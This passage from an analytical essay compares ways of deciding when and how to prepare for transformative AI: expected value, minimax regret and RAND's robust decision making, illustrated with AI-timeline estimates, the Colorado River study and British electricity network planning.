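Taylor's reasoning about the first row helps explain why 2035 comes out best. If AI arrives in 2027, it will probably improve very quickly, and the United States will probably lead. Taylor puts the chance of an American coup at 22% in that case, falling to 7% by 2045 as the world prepares. But China is more likely to lead at later dates, and Taylor gives extreme concentration of power about a 50% chance if it does. The American share of the total risk falls from about 19 percentage points in 2027 to 2 in 2045, while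 the Chinese share rises from 5 to 25, and their sum is lowest between those dates.

Taylor's values for V are about three to five times as high as MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates affect which date should take priority. V is 1.29 times as high in 2035 as in 2027 for Taylor, and 1.54 times for MacAskill. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in 2027, before allowing for how likely each date is.

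These ratios are fragile. Nearly all of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection. If those two rows were the same at both dates, the ratios would fall to about 1.04 and 1.06. Taylor describes the figures in both rows as guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. Both admit that they could easily have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the idea that V belongs in the calculation than about the numbers.

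### Adding the probabilities

Suppose that the three dates have illustrative probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that the same effort would cut takeover risk equally at each.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Priority with Taylor's values | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| Priority with MacAskill's values | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

Preparing for 2035 ranks first with both Taylor's and MacAskill's values. With Taylor's values, work aimed at 2027 would rank higher only if it cut the risk about 1.7 times as much as work aimed at 2035. With MacAskill's, it would have to cut the risk about 2.1 times as much.

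A different forecast can reverse this. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so a funder who trusts that group might use probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With equal risk reduction, 2027 would then rank first under both authors' values, though only narrowly under MacAskill's.

But equal risk reduction is unlikely, and the better date depends on what a person has to offer. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field could do enough extra good in 2027 to make up for its lower V. They expect money to do more around 2035, because new projects take time to grow and funders may be able to hire AI workers by then. If a funder's resources grew by 10% to 25% a year, roughly the past range for the effective altruism movement, they would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at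 the end of 2027. Other groups will probably also be spending more by then, so each dollar would achieve less.

That advice is almost a year old. The end of 2027 is now only about a year away, so a grant meant for that date has to go mostly to people already doing the work.

For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend preparing for later dates, such as 2045. They expect AI to improve more slowly if it arrives late, which would give institutions more time to prevent a takeover. But under the illustrative probabilities, a better chance of avoiding a takeover isn't enough to put 2045 ahead of 2035. If that chance is 75% in 2035, it can be at most a third higher in 2045, and 2045 is a quarter less likely, so the two differences would at best cancel out. Preparing for 2045 would come first only if people could also raise V by more in 2045 than in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill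 are unsure whether they could, because people will understand the problem better by then but will probably have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

### Hedging without betting

Diminishing returns favour a split here too, rather than aiming all work at 2035, the date with the highest priority in the table. If each doubling of the effort aimed at a date adds the same amount of good, the best split is in proportion to the priorities. With either author's values, about half the effort then goes to 2035, 25% to 30% to 2027 and the rest to 2045.

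In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord also favours a portfolio. He recommends putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little of this hedging. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far and be betting on an early arrival rather than hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

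Betting on an early date would displace work whose benefits build over time. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Over three years, quicker projects would have achieved more than either. Ord picked successes, though, and most new organisations and fields don't grow like this. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after taking AI into account.

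In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that a five-year project with ten times the value of the alternative can be worth choosing even if the risk of an early arrival halves its expected value. Each person doesn't need to hedge across every date, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible one and people specialise in the dates where they can do most.

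Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to maximise impact, as a common mistake. Regret here means the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made obsolete, whereas minimax regret measures how far a plan could fall short of the best alternative. Suppose a slow project does 10 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, while a quick one does 1 unit either way. The slow project falls short by at most 1 unit and the quick one by as much as 9, so minimax regret favours the slow project. Someone who fears only the wasted years counts the 1-unit loss and ignores the 9-unit loss. Expected value also favours the slow project unless the probability of early arrival is above 90%.

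### The case for concentrating on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Ord's essay that most people should focus on early dates. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. Greenblatt also thinks that preparing for early dates has more leverage, because fewer people are working on them, the risk is higher, and plans can be more specific because less will have changed by then.

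Leverage of this kind can change priorities a lot. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) starts from Greenblatt's rough view of when the most important AI decisions will happen, then assumes that effort has three times as much leverage before 2029 as between 2029 and 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|
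| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

For example, tlevin considers someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the leverage adjustment, the degree is slightly better than starting work at once, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 60. With the adjustment it is worse, at 61 against 87. tlevin adapted the multiplier of three, a crude guess, from survey answers to a slightly different question. But the degree would be worse with any multiplier above 1.2, so the decision depends mostly on whether early work has a real advantage, and much less on its size.

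### Does work for one date help at another?

The priority rule treats work for one date as useless at the others. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt claims that early-date work generally transfers well to late dates and does little harm there, while late-date work tends to transfer less well to early dates. If this is right, early-date work can be the better choice even when an early arrival is unlikely.

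How unlikely depends on two numbers. Let a be the value that early-date work has if AI arrives late, as a share of what late-date work would achieve. Let b be the value that late-date work has if AI arrives early, as a share of what early-date work would achieve. If the two kinds of work do equally well at their own dates, and p is the probability of early arrival, early-date work is better when

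p/(1 − p) > (1 − a)/(1 − b)

If early-date and late-date work transfer equally well to the other scenario, preparing for early arrival is better only when its probability, p, is above 50%. If late-date work keeps 10% of its value in an early world (b = 0.1) and early-date work keeps 50% of its value in a late world (a = 0.5), the threshold falls to 36%. If a is 0.8 instead, it falls to 18%. With b still at 0.1, someone who accepts Ord's 20% for early arrival should therefore favour early-date work only if they believe it keeps nearly 80% of its value in a late world. That seems high for plans that depend on particular companies and techniques, but perhaps not for training researchers.

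Ord also gives reasons why early-date work could do damage if AI arrives late. People who expect AI soon may compromise their principles to please the companies and politicians now in power. They may also issue urgent warnings that discredit them when the predicted date passes. If this damage cancelled all the benefits in a late world, a would be 0 and the threshold would be 53%.

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) makes a case for a higher b. Researchers could hand an unfinished theory to AI systems, which might complete in months what would have taken people decades. The more that people have already worked out, the better they can direct the AI. With a at 0.8, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 18% to 29%.

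Critics replied that AI companies might not spend computing power on research their leaders don't respect, and that a mistaken theory could misdirect the AI. One of them guessed that an early arrival still cuts the usefulness of slow research by a factor of ten, which would put b back near 0.1. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, so handing theoretical work to it looks more realistic than it did in 2025. But those problems were already stated precisely, whereas much of the theory behind AI safety is not.

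### Acting on the 30th percentile

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to prepare for an early arrival and reasons to prepare for a late one. Like Greenblatt, Delaney mentions neglect and predictability as reasons for an early focus. Another is that an early focus keeps options open, because people can change plans if AI doesn't arrive early, whereas people who prepared for a late date can't recover lost time. Building a community is an exception, because nobody can rush it at the end.

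One reason to prepare for later dates is that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. International agreements may also need many steps in sequence. A future American government might be more willing to regulate AI, and the best futures may require more time to prepare.

Delaney gives one argument for preparing for early arrival and another for preparing for late arrival, and which one applies depends on how large the risk is. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives late. Early arrival then accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points of total risk, so work to reduce the risk should focus there. But someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if AI arrives early may do better to prepare for late arrival, where effort still has a chance of success.

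Delaney thinks the reasons to prepare for early dates are slightly stronger, and tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. That date varies widely between forecasts. Interpolating between published figures gives about early 2029 for Greenblatt, 2033 for Ord and the mid-2040s for the LEAP experts, although their milestones differ. Delaney calls the proposal very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all dates.

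### What remains without trusted probabilities

Someone who trusts no forecast of when AI will arrive can't use the 30th percentile to choose a date to prepare for. The transfer argument also depends on a forecast, unless early-date work is at least as good as late-date work even when AI arrives late. Early-date work would then dominate, but Greenblatt doesn't claim that it does.

The case for giving 2035 the largest share is stronger. With Taylor's values, minimax regret gives 39% of the effort to 2027, 53% to 2035 and 8% to 2045. With MacAskill's, the shares are 25%, 52% and 23%. These shares assume that returns are constant, that work aimed at one date doesn't help at another, and that effort cuts takeover risk equally at each date. Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities for the dates, but it does require estimates of leverage. If effort aimed at 2027 cut the risk twice as much as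 effort aimed at the other dates, the shares with Taylor's values would be 61% for 2027, 39% for 2035 and nothing for 2045.

A funder could also keep a range of forecasts. If preparing for either date reduced risk equally, 2035 would beat 2027 under all of them as long as none made 2027 more than 1.29 times as likely as 2035. In a separate discussion, Greenblatt rejects acting only when an action looks good across a whole range of probabilities. Greenblatt argues that a range wide enough to include every plausible belief would run from nearly 0 to 1 and rule out almost any action, so people usually do better with their best estimate. This is a fair objection to very wide ranges, but it is weaker where evidence limits the range, as it does for the 10% to 50% defended earlier.

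The case for having different people specialise in different arrival dates depends least on the forecast. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies should focus on very early dates and high-school students on later ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A student can do almost nothing about an arrival in 2027, so 2027 is the wrong date for them to prepare for at any defensible probability.

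*Enough about AI timelines* argues more generally that a strong project shouldn't depend on every small change in the forecasts. A slow project with ten times the value of the alternative meets that standard, because it stays ahead until the chance that AI interrupts it reaches 90%. The master's degree doesn't meet it, because even without any adjustment for leverage, the degree would lose its lead if the share of important decisions before 2029 rose from 15% to 19% and the shares for 2029 to 2036 stayed the same.

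## Government planning without a date: robust decision making

A researcher can specialise in one arrival date and leave the others to colleagues, but a government will be responsible for public safety and employment whenever transformative AI arrives. Its agencies may also never agree on a forecast. RAND's robust decision making suits planners in this position because it starts from a plan instead of a forecast.

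The method grew partly out of a dispute at RAND over computer simulations of war. In April 1982, a British fleet set sail to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Everyone knew which forces would take part, and sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight and not predictions, and the sceptics questioned how useful such insight was.

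*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the founding work on robust decision making, argues that analysts can use a model that can't predict the future to see what follows from each set of assumptions. If they run it with thousands of different sets and a plan does well in nearly all of them, the case for the plan doesn't depend on any one set being right.

### How the method works

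1. **Frame the decision.** Planners and the people affected list their goals, the actions they could take and the uncertainties they can't control. They also need at least one model of how actions lead to results.
2. **Run each plan through many futures.** Lempert and colleagues suggest anything from hundreds to millions. The futures should be as varied as the evidence allows.
3. **Find out when the plan fails.** Algorithms search the results for a short description of the futures in which the plan misses its goals. This step is called scenario discovery.
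4. **Revise the plan and test it again.** Planners can add a hedge, or make the plan adaptive by choosing *signposts* to monitor and *triggers*, the values at which they will change course.

Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. They took the idea partly from Savage's minimax regret, but "reasonably well" is not an exact rule for choosing a plan. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that applied methods of this kind often lack a clear rule for ranking options. Helgeson thinks they mainly help at an earlier stage. Minimax regret and expected value both need a finished table of options, states and payoffs, and robust decision making is largely a way to work out what belongs in that table.

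Helgeson illustrates this with a simplified study of Boston's water supply. The analysts first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would give the existing reservoirs less than a 95% chance of meeting demand in a given year. That divided all possible climates into two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had only one probability to estimate. But "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, and the dividing line may be in the wrong place for a different plan.

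### The Colorado River study

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Their study, completed in 2012, combined many possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation. The planners simulated the river month by month to 2060 in each of the resulting 23,508 futures.

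One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lake fell below that level in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the lake was at risk when the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already included such conditions, so planners could take them seriously without accepting a climate forecast.

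The planners then tested four packages of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. They put the measures in order but set no dates for them. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years, and started the next measure on the list when these fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

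In follow-on work, Evan Bloom compared adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Keeping the current management led to high regret if the river turned out dry, as did carrying out every measure if it turned out wet. The adaptive plans were more balanced, although some still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom found no single best set of triggers, because plans that reacted sooner failed less often but could cost more.

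### Six futures for the three-programme table

The funder can use the same steps on a much smaller scale. The three-programme table gave every payoff as a single number, but nobody knows the payoffs that precisely. Suppose safety's payoff under early arrival could be 40, 100 or 160, and slow investment's payoff under late arrival could be 40, 80 or 120. With everything else unchanged, this gives six futures. The table shows the regret of five possible budgets in each future.

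| Budget | Early, safety 40 | Early, safety 100 | Early, safety 160 | Late, slow 40 | Late, slow 80 | Late, slow 120 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety | 15 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| All slow investment | 45 | 90 | 150 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| All aid | 0 | 45 | 105 | 0 | 25 | 65 | 105 |
| 25% safety, 75% aid | 3.75 | 33.75 | 78.75 | 8.75 | 33.75 | 73.75 | 78.75 |
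| 60% safety, 40% slow | 27 | 36 | 60 | 27 | 36 | 60 | 60 |

With fixed payoffs, the split with the lowest maximum regret was 25% safety and 75% aid. When payoffs can vary, that split's regret can reach 78.75, while the regret from 60% safety and 40% slow investment never exceeds 60. No other split has a lower maximum, because every split would have an average regret of at least 60 if the futures with payoffs of 160 and 120 had probabilities of 40% and 60%. Aid now gets nothing because the other two programmes might achieve far more than it can.

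Suppose the funder counts any regret above 40 as a failure. The split of 25% safety and 75% aid then fails in two futures, one early and one late. Analysts judge a description of such failures by its *coverage*, the share of failures it includes, and its *density*, the share of the futures it includes that are failures. "AI arrives early" does badly on both, since it includes only one of the failures and also two futures in which the split succeeds. "The programme suited to the actual date does much better than expected" includes both failures and nothing else. For this funder, better evidence about what safety grants and research institutes achieve might therefore be more useful than another forecast of the arrival date.

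The result also depends on how the funder measures success. If the goal were to do at least 45 units of good in every future, the original split would meet it, because its lowest payoff is 46.25. The 60/40 split would fall short in three futures, with payoffs of 28, 28 and 44. A government department that has to guarantee a minimum service might reasonably keep most of its money in aid, even though it could miss a much better result.

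The funder can try to reduce the largest regret further by making the plan adaptive. Suppose it spends half the budget now and holds the rest for a review in two years. If an early arrival then looks likely, the remaining money goes to safety, though the delay halves the good it can do there. Otherwise, the money goes to slow investment, where the delay loses almost nothing if AI is decades away. The best split of the first half is then about 92% for safety and 8% for slow investment. If the funder judges the date correctly at the review, the largest regret falls from 60 to 46.

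### What RAND recommends for AI

RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting applies much of this outlook to government policy but doesn't test any plans in simulated futures. Sarma and colleagues start with a common argument for preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will only have trained staff and built testing facilities sooner than they had to.

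Sarma and colleagues then set out the harms of preparing too early, which are easier to overlook. Money spent on speculative threats can't go to present problems. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply with them, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument for early preparation could justify almost any precaution. In regret terms, they describe the harm each mistake would do but don't estimate its size, so a finance ministry couldn't use their account to decide how much to spend.

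They avoid choosing between the two sides by looking for policies that are worthwhile whenever transformative AI arrives, such as building technical expertise within government, developing the ability to test AI systems, tracking AI progress, and creating forums for international coordination. By contrast, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense only if it arrives late.

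The right time to act also varies by policy area. Security policy should respond to what AI systems can do in the laboratory, since a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to models before release, and Sarma and colleagues advise them to plan for the earlier plausible dates. Policies on jobs can wait for visible effects on wages and employment, but governments need to start preparing the systems that deliver them earlier, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining may take years of legislation and administration.

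Sarma and colleagues want support for domestic AI research and computing infrastructure to continue whatever the forecast, because such investments take years to mature. This is harder to accept as a policy that doesn't depend on the date, because enough public money for AI development could bring the date forward and leave less time for everything else on the list. They acknowledge elsewhere that optimistic forecasts can attract funding and speed up development, but don't apply the point to this recommendation.

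People often call policies such as outside testing of AI systems, monitoring the economy and better security at AI companies "no regret", because they would help whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. "Useful at any date" might be a better name, since a policy with literally no regret would have to be the best use of the money in every future. None of the five budgets above comes close to that, and even aid, which does 55 units of good in all six futures, has a regret of 105 in one of them. The distinction matters if transformative AI arrives very soon, because a modest testing programme would still have done some good but could fall far short of what the government needed.

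The report's advice on triggers is less settled. Its summary calls for concrete ones, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners reconsider any scenario with a late arrival. But the strategy chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy.

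These two positions are compatible if a trigger only starts a review. That is a much weaker commitment than the one in the Colorado simulations, where crossing a threshold started the next project, because a government can carry out the review and then do nothing.

### Whether the choice of futures hides a forecast

Robust decision making is meant to let planners proceed without agreeing on probabilities, but they still have to choose which futures to include. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) describes the usual practice, in which analysts treat all futures as equally likely at first and judge their likelihood later, with the people affected. Treating futures equally is itself a judgement, because the results depend on which futures are included. In the six-future exercise, all safety keeps regret to 40 or less in four futures, and all slow investment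 does so in three. If an analyst adds an arrival in 2050 with the same payoffs as 2070, there are nine futures. All safety then keeps regret within that limit in five and all slow investment in six, so slow investment overtakes safety without any new evidence about AI.

Minimax regret doesn't change when an analyst adds copies of existing futures, but it is sensitive to extreme futures. If the funder had dismissed the payoffs of 160 and 120 as too optimistic, a split of 25% safety and 75% aid would still be the best hedge, with a largest regret of 33.75.

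Studies give mixed evidence on how much the choice of futures matters. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), Quinn and colleagues studied part of the Colorado basin where hundreds of users hold rights to the water. They built one set of futures around recent history, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and one wide enough to span the other three. The ranking of users by robustness differed between the sets. In *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues also varied the futures, using a standard test case called the Lake Problem. The robustness scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the options changed little. The funder's case is more like the Colorado one, since the choice of futures determines whether aid gets most of the budget or none of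 it.

Lempert and colleagues accept that the method is most vulnerable when the futures aren't varied enough. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first, then remove those that affect the result but prove implausible on closer examination. This seems sensible, although someone still has to decide what counts as implausible.

Their better reply is that planners can bring in probabilities at the end, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and ask what probabilities would change the conclusion. In the funder's case, the safety-aid split does 2.25 units more good than the safety-slow split at the middle payoffs of 100 and 80, whichever date is correct. If the gap between the probabilities of the high and low payoffs is the same for both programmes, the safety-slow split has the higher expected value at both dates only if the high payoffs are at least 14 percentage points more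 likely than the low ones, for example 34% against 20%. The trustees could discuss whether the gap is that large without settling when AI will arrive.

### When a robust plan is mediocre

A plan that does tolerably well in every future may not be the best plan in any of them. Neither of the two splits, for example, has the highest payoff in any of the six futures. Someone with a good forecast can do better by acting on it than by choosing either split. If the probability of early arrival is 20% and the middle payoffs are right, slow investment is worth 66 on average, compared with 48 for the 60/40 split.

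Lempert and colleagues partly meet this objection by defining robustness through comparison with the alternatives, so a plan that is safe but far worse than the others doesn't count as robust. Adaptive plans can also recover some of the loss, since planners can move money towards the better programme as they learn more.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert also argues that when the world is complex and deeply uncertain, advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he calls the search for predictions "sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change. The concern applies to AI policy too, because a law justified by a 2027 arrival date will be easy to attack in 2028 if transformative AI has not arrived, even if the law is a good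 one.

Planners can still use forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, also at RAND, treat them as one input among several and think some of the underlying signals, such as trends in computing power, can guide near-term action. A plan that performs well only when the probability of early arrival is 1% has little value, because that is far below the 10% to 50% range defended earlier. Robust decision making can use such a range because, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, analysts can test plans against many probability distributions as well as many futures.

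### Triggers that come too late

An adaptive plan depends on the funder reading the signs correctly. The two-stage plan had a largest regret of 46, assuming the funder judged the date correctly at the review. If the funder misses the signs of an early arrival and puts the second half into slow investment, the regret can reach 81. After a false alarm, it can reach 96. Both are higher than the largest regret of 60 under the fixed 60/40 split, so a funder who doubts its ability to recognise an early arrival should probably keep the fixed split.

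Evidence can also build up slowly. Bloom simulated a future in which the Colorado River's flow declines severely. In 2012 the simulated planner gives that decline a 25% chance. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still isn't certain that the decline is severe. Few AI forecasts leave that much time. Sarma and colleagues say that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI appears in the late 2020s, and they want governments to track several indicators in real time.

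The indicators go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which the best models remained well below expert level. By September, AI had solved nearly all of it. The sign Sarma and colleagues consider most relevant to rapid progress is how much AI is speeding up AI research, which companies are best placed to measure but may not want to share. Even with METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, officials can't tell whether AI has automated half of the research there, so they could argue for months about whether the second trigger has been reached.

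Lempert and colleagues argue that near-term actions should shape the options open to later decision-makers, who will revisit the plan. So before a trigger occurs, a government should prepare to respond quickly, for example by hiring experts, drafting emergency powers and arranging access to unreleased models.

Triggers are more useful when the government can respond within the warning time they give. If a testing laboratory takes three years to build and the trigger might come one year before transformative AI, waiting for the trigger could leave the laboratory unfinished when it is needed. The government has to decide now whether to build it, based on how likely an early arrival is and how much the laboratory would cost if transformative AI came late. Triggers work better for measures that officials can prepare in advance and carry out within weeks, such as restricting access to a dangerous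 model.

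## Electricity networks and climate policy: regret rules in practice

Electricity planners have a problem much like the funder's, but they can measure the costs. A power line takes years to build and lasts for decades, and its value depends on how much wind power, hydrogen and electric heating the country ends up with. Since at least 2015, planners in Great Britain have used minimax regret for such decisions, under the name Least Worst Regret.

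National Grid ESO, the company that ran the electricity system, used the rule each year to decide how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter and which new lines and upgrades to start. Its publicly owned successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), inherited the rule. Under NESO's rules for lines and upgrades, a project was critical if, in at least one scenario, the best year to deliver it was the earliest possible year. Planners then calculated regret to decide whether to go ahead with critical projects at once. A funder could likewise apply the rule only to money it has to commit this year.

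Anderson and Zachary give several reasons why planners like minimax regret. It doesn't require probabilities, and nobody can say how likely it is that British homes will switch to hydrogen heating. It also gives a public body a clear procedure, which helps to avoid suspicions of favouritism when a decision makes or loses money for particular firms. Finally, costs that the planners' choice can't change don't affect the result, such as the cost of a hydrogen network when they are deciding how many power stations to build. The same was true of the unavoidable damage in the three-programme example.

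### Two scenarios out of nineteen

The 2015 capacity report considered five main scenarios and 14 variations for the winter of 2019–20. In each, the cost of securing a given capacity was

£49,000 × megawatts secured + £17,000 × expected megawatt-hours of unmet demand

If the planners had known which scenario was correct, they would have added capacity until the last megawatt was needed for only about 2.9 hours that winter (49,000/17,000). Because they didn't know, they chose the capacity that minimised the largest regret, which was 47.8 gigawatts.

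Anderson and Zachary show that two of the variations, one at each extreme, determined this figure. The planners could have deleted the other 17 scenarios, including all five main ones, without changing the recommendation, because in a problem like this one a scenario that lies between others never affects the result. National Grid ESO tested its choice of scenarios more thoroughly in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up. But in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

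The energy regulator, Ofgem, had a related worry about new power lines, and in September 2016 it asked for a further review of the method. According to NESO's predecessor, Ofgem feared that using Least Worst Regret with Gone Green, a scenario that assumed rapid growth in renewable energy, could make unnecessary projects look worthwhile. More recently, the complaint has been that the rule leads to too little building. NESO describes it as risk-averse and doubts that it suits investment ahead of need. Both complaints could be right, because the result depends heavily on which extreme scenarios are included.

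The dependence on which scenarios are included can be worse when projects are all-or-nothing. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the regret rule recommends building nothing. Removing any one scenario changes the recommendation, and each removal gives a different one.

### A project that blocks another without being built

Adding an option can change a minimax regret choice even if nobody picks the new option, as the locked fund did for the funder. Anderson and Zachary give an example in which this removes a project from the plan. The table shows what each of three projects adds to total costs, so negative numbers are savings. The planner can build any combination, and the costs add up.

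| Scenario | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

With all three projects available, the planner should build only Y, whose largest regret is 2. If Z is withdrawn, the planner should build both X and Y.

| Package | Largest regret with Z available | Largest regret without Z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| X | 5 | 3 |
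| Y | 2 | 2 |
| X and Y | 3 | 1 |

(The packages that include Z have largest regrets of 3 to 6.)

The change comes from scenario C. Without Z, the most the planner can save there is 2, by building Y. With Z, building Y and Z together would save 4, so the regret of every package in the table rises by 2 in that scenario. X and Y together then have a regret of 3, and the regret rule favours Y alone. The firm behind X loses its contract because Z was added as an option, even though Z is not built. If the planner minimised expected cost instead, X would be worth building whenever the probability of C was below one half, with or without Z.

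Anderson and Zachary also prove that adding a rival with suitable costs can make any option win, provided that option is the cheapest in at least one scenario. Foundations can reduce this risk by settling the list of options before anyone calculates regrets.

Minimax regret can also recommend different choices when projects are reviewed separately rather than together. Suppose that, for each of two identical projects, building it causes a regret of 3 in scenario A and not building it causes a regret of 4 in scenario B. A planner who reviews them one at a time builds both, since 3 is less than 4. A planner who reviews them together builds only one, because the largest possible regret is then 4, compared with 6 for building both and 8 for building neither. Building one is a reasonable hedge, but a foundation whose health and AI teams each minimised their own largest regret could end up with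 a budget that the rule would reject as a whole.

### Repairs to the rule

National Grid ESO developed Least Worst Weighted Regret, which gives scenarios different weights, with the University of Melbourne and tested it in 2020–21. From the following year, according to NESO's methodology, planners used it to help a committee discuss marginal projects. If a funder multiplied the early regrets in the three-programme table by 0.2 and the late ones by 0.8, the largest weighted regret would be 48 for safety, 18 for slow investment and 20 for aid. The choice would therefore move from aid to slow investment.

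Anderson and Zachary suggest using probabilities more loosely. The planner chooses some core scenarios and attaches more extreme versions to each, assuming that no extreme version is more likely than its core. The planner then minimises the largest expected regret over all probabilities that fit this assumption. More scenarios affect the result, and an extreme one can't determine it alone.

Ranking scenarios by likelihood helps less when the stakes are enormous. Suppose the funder keeps the ordinary early arrival, where safety work is worth 100, and adds an extreme version where it is worth 10,000. Plain minimax regret puts 99.4% of the budget into safety. Requiring the extreme version to be no more likely than the ordinary one lowers this only to 98.8%. If the funder judges the extreme version at most a hundredth as likely, safety's share falls to about 76% and the rest goes into slow investment,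 but making that judgement already means starting to use probabilities.

The other proposal is to measure regret from the *median* option in each scenario instead of the best one, so that one extreme option has much less influence. Under this rule, a funder who can pay for only one programme chooses aid whether or not the locked fund is on the list.

However, a cruder trick can manipulate median regret. Suppose a supporter of safety work adds two slightly worse copies of it to the original three programmes. Each copy is worth 99 if AI arrives early and 19 if it arrives late. The median payoffs become 99 and 20, aid falls 44 short of the median in the early case, and the rule switches to safety work. Adding the copies would not change the choice under ordinary minimax regret, because they are never the best option.

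### What British planners use now

NESO commissioned a study of alternative decision methods for its new national network plan. In that study, *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods that included ones similar to each of the six approaches open to the funder. They rejected minimising the largest cost, the planners' version of maximin, as overly conservative. They considered robust decision making useful but complex and hard to communicate. They shortlisted Least Worst Regret, info-gap analysis, stochastic optimisation (which uses probabilities) and robust Bayesian analysis, then scored these against 16 criteria. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and Least Worst Regret second. The ability to explain a result counted for 19% of the score and the ability to manage uncertainty for 9%, so the ranking partly reflects a public body's need to justify its decisions. Zachary,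 a co-author of the earlier critique, was on this team.

Robust Bayesian analysis is a practical way to use a credal set. The planner calculates each option's expected cost under many sets of probabilities and looks for an option that is the cheapest, or close to it, under nearly all of them.

Palmer and colleagues compared the two leading methods on data from a past network decision, with five possible upgrades, 32 combinations of them and four scenarios. Both methods favoured building all five upgrades. Palmer and colleagues then raised the cost of that package in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%, and the result under Least Worst Regret changed to a package of four. The result under robust Bayesian analysis also changed, but that analysis showed how close the decision was. The four-upgrade package was cheapest for 57% of the sets of probabilities they tried, and building all five was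 cheapest for most of the rest.

The switch would have cost consumers very little. The £10 million increase was 0.04% of the total, which implies a total of about £25 billion, and neither package's expected cost was ever more than £10 million above the lowest. The example supports reporting near-ties, but it is weak evidence that minimax regret leads to expensive mistakes.

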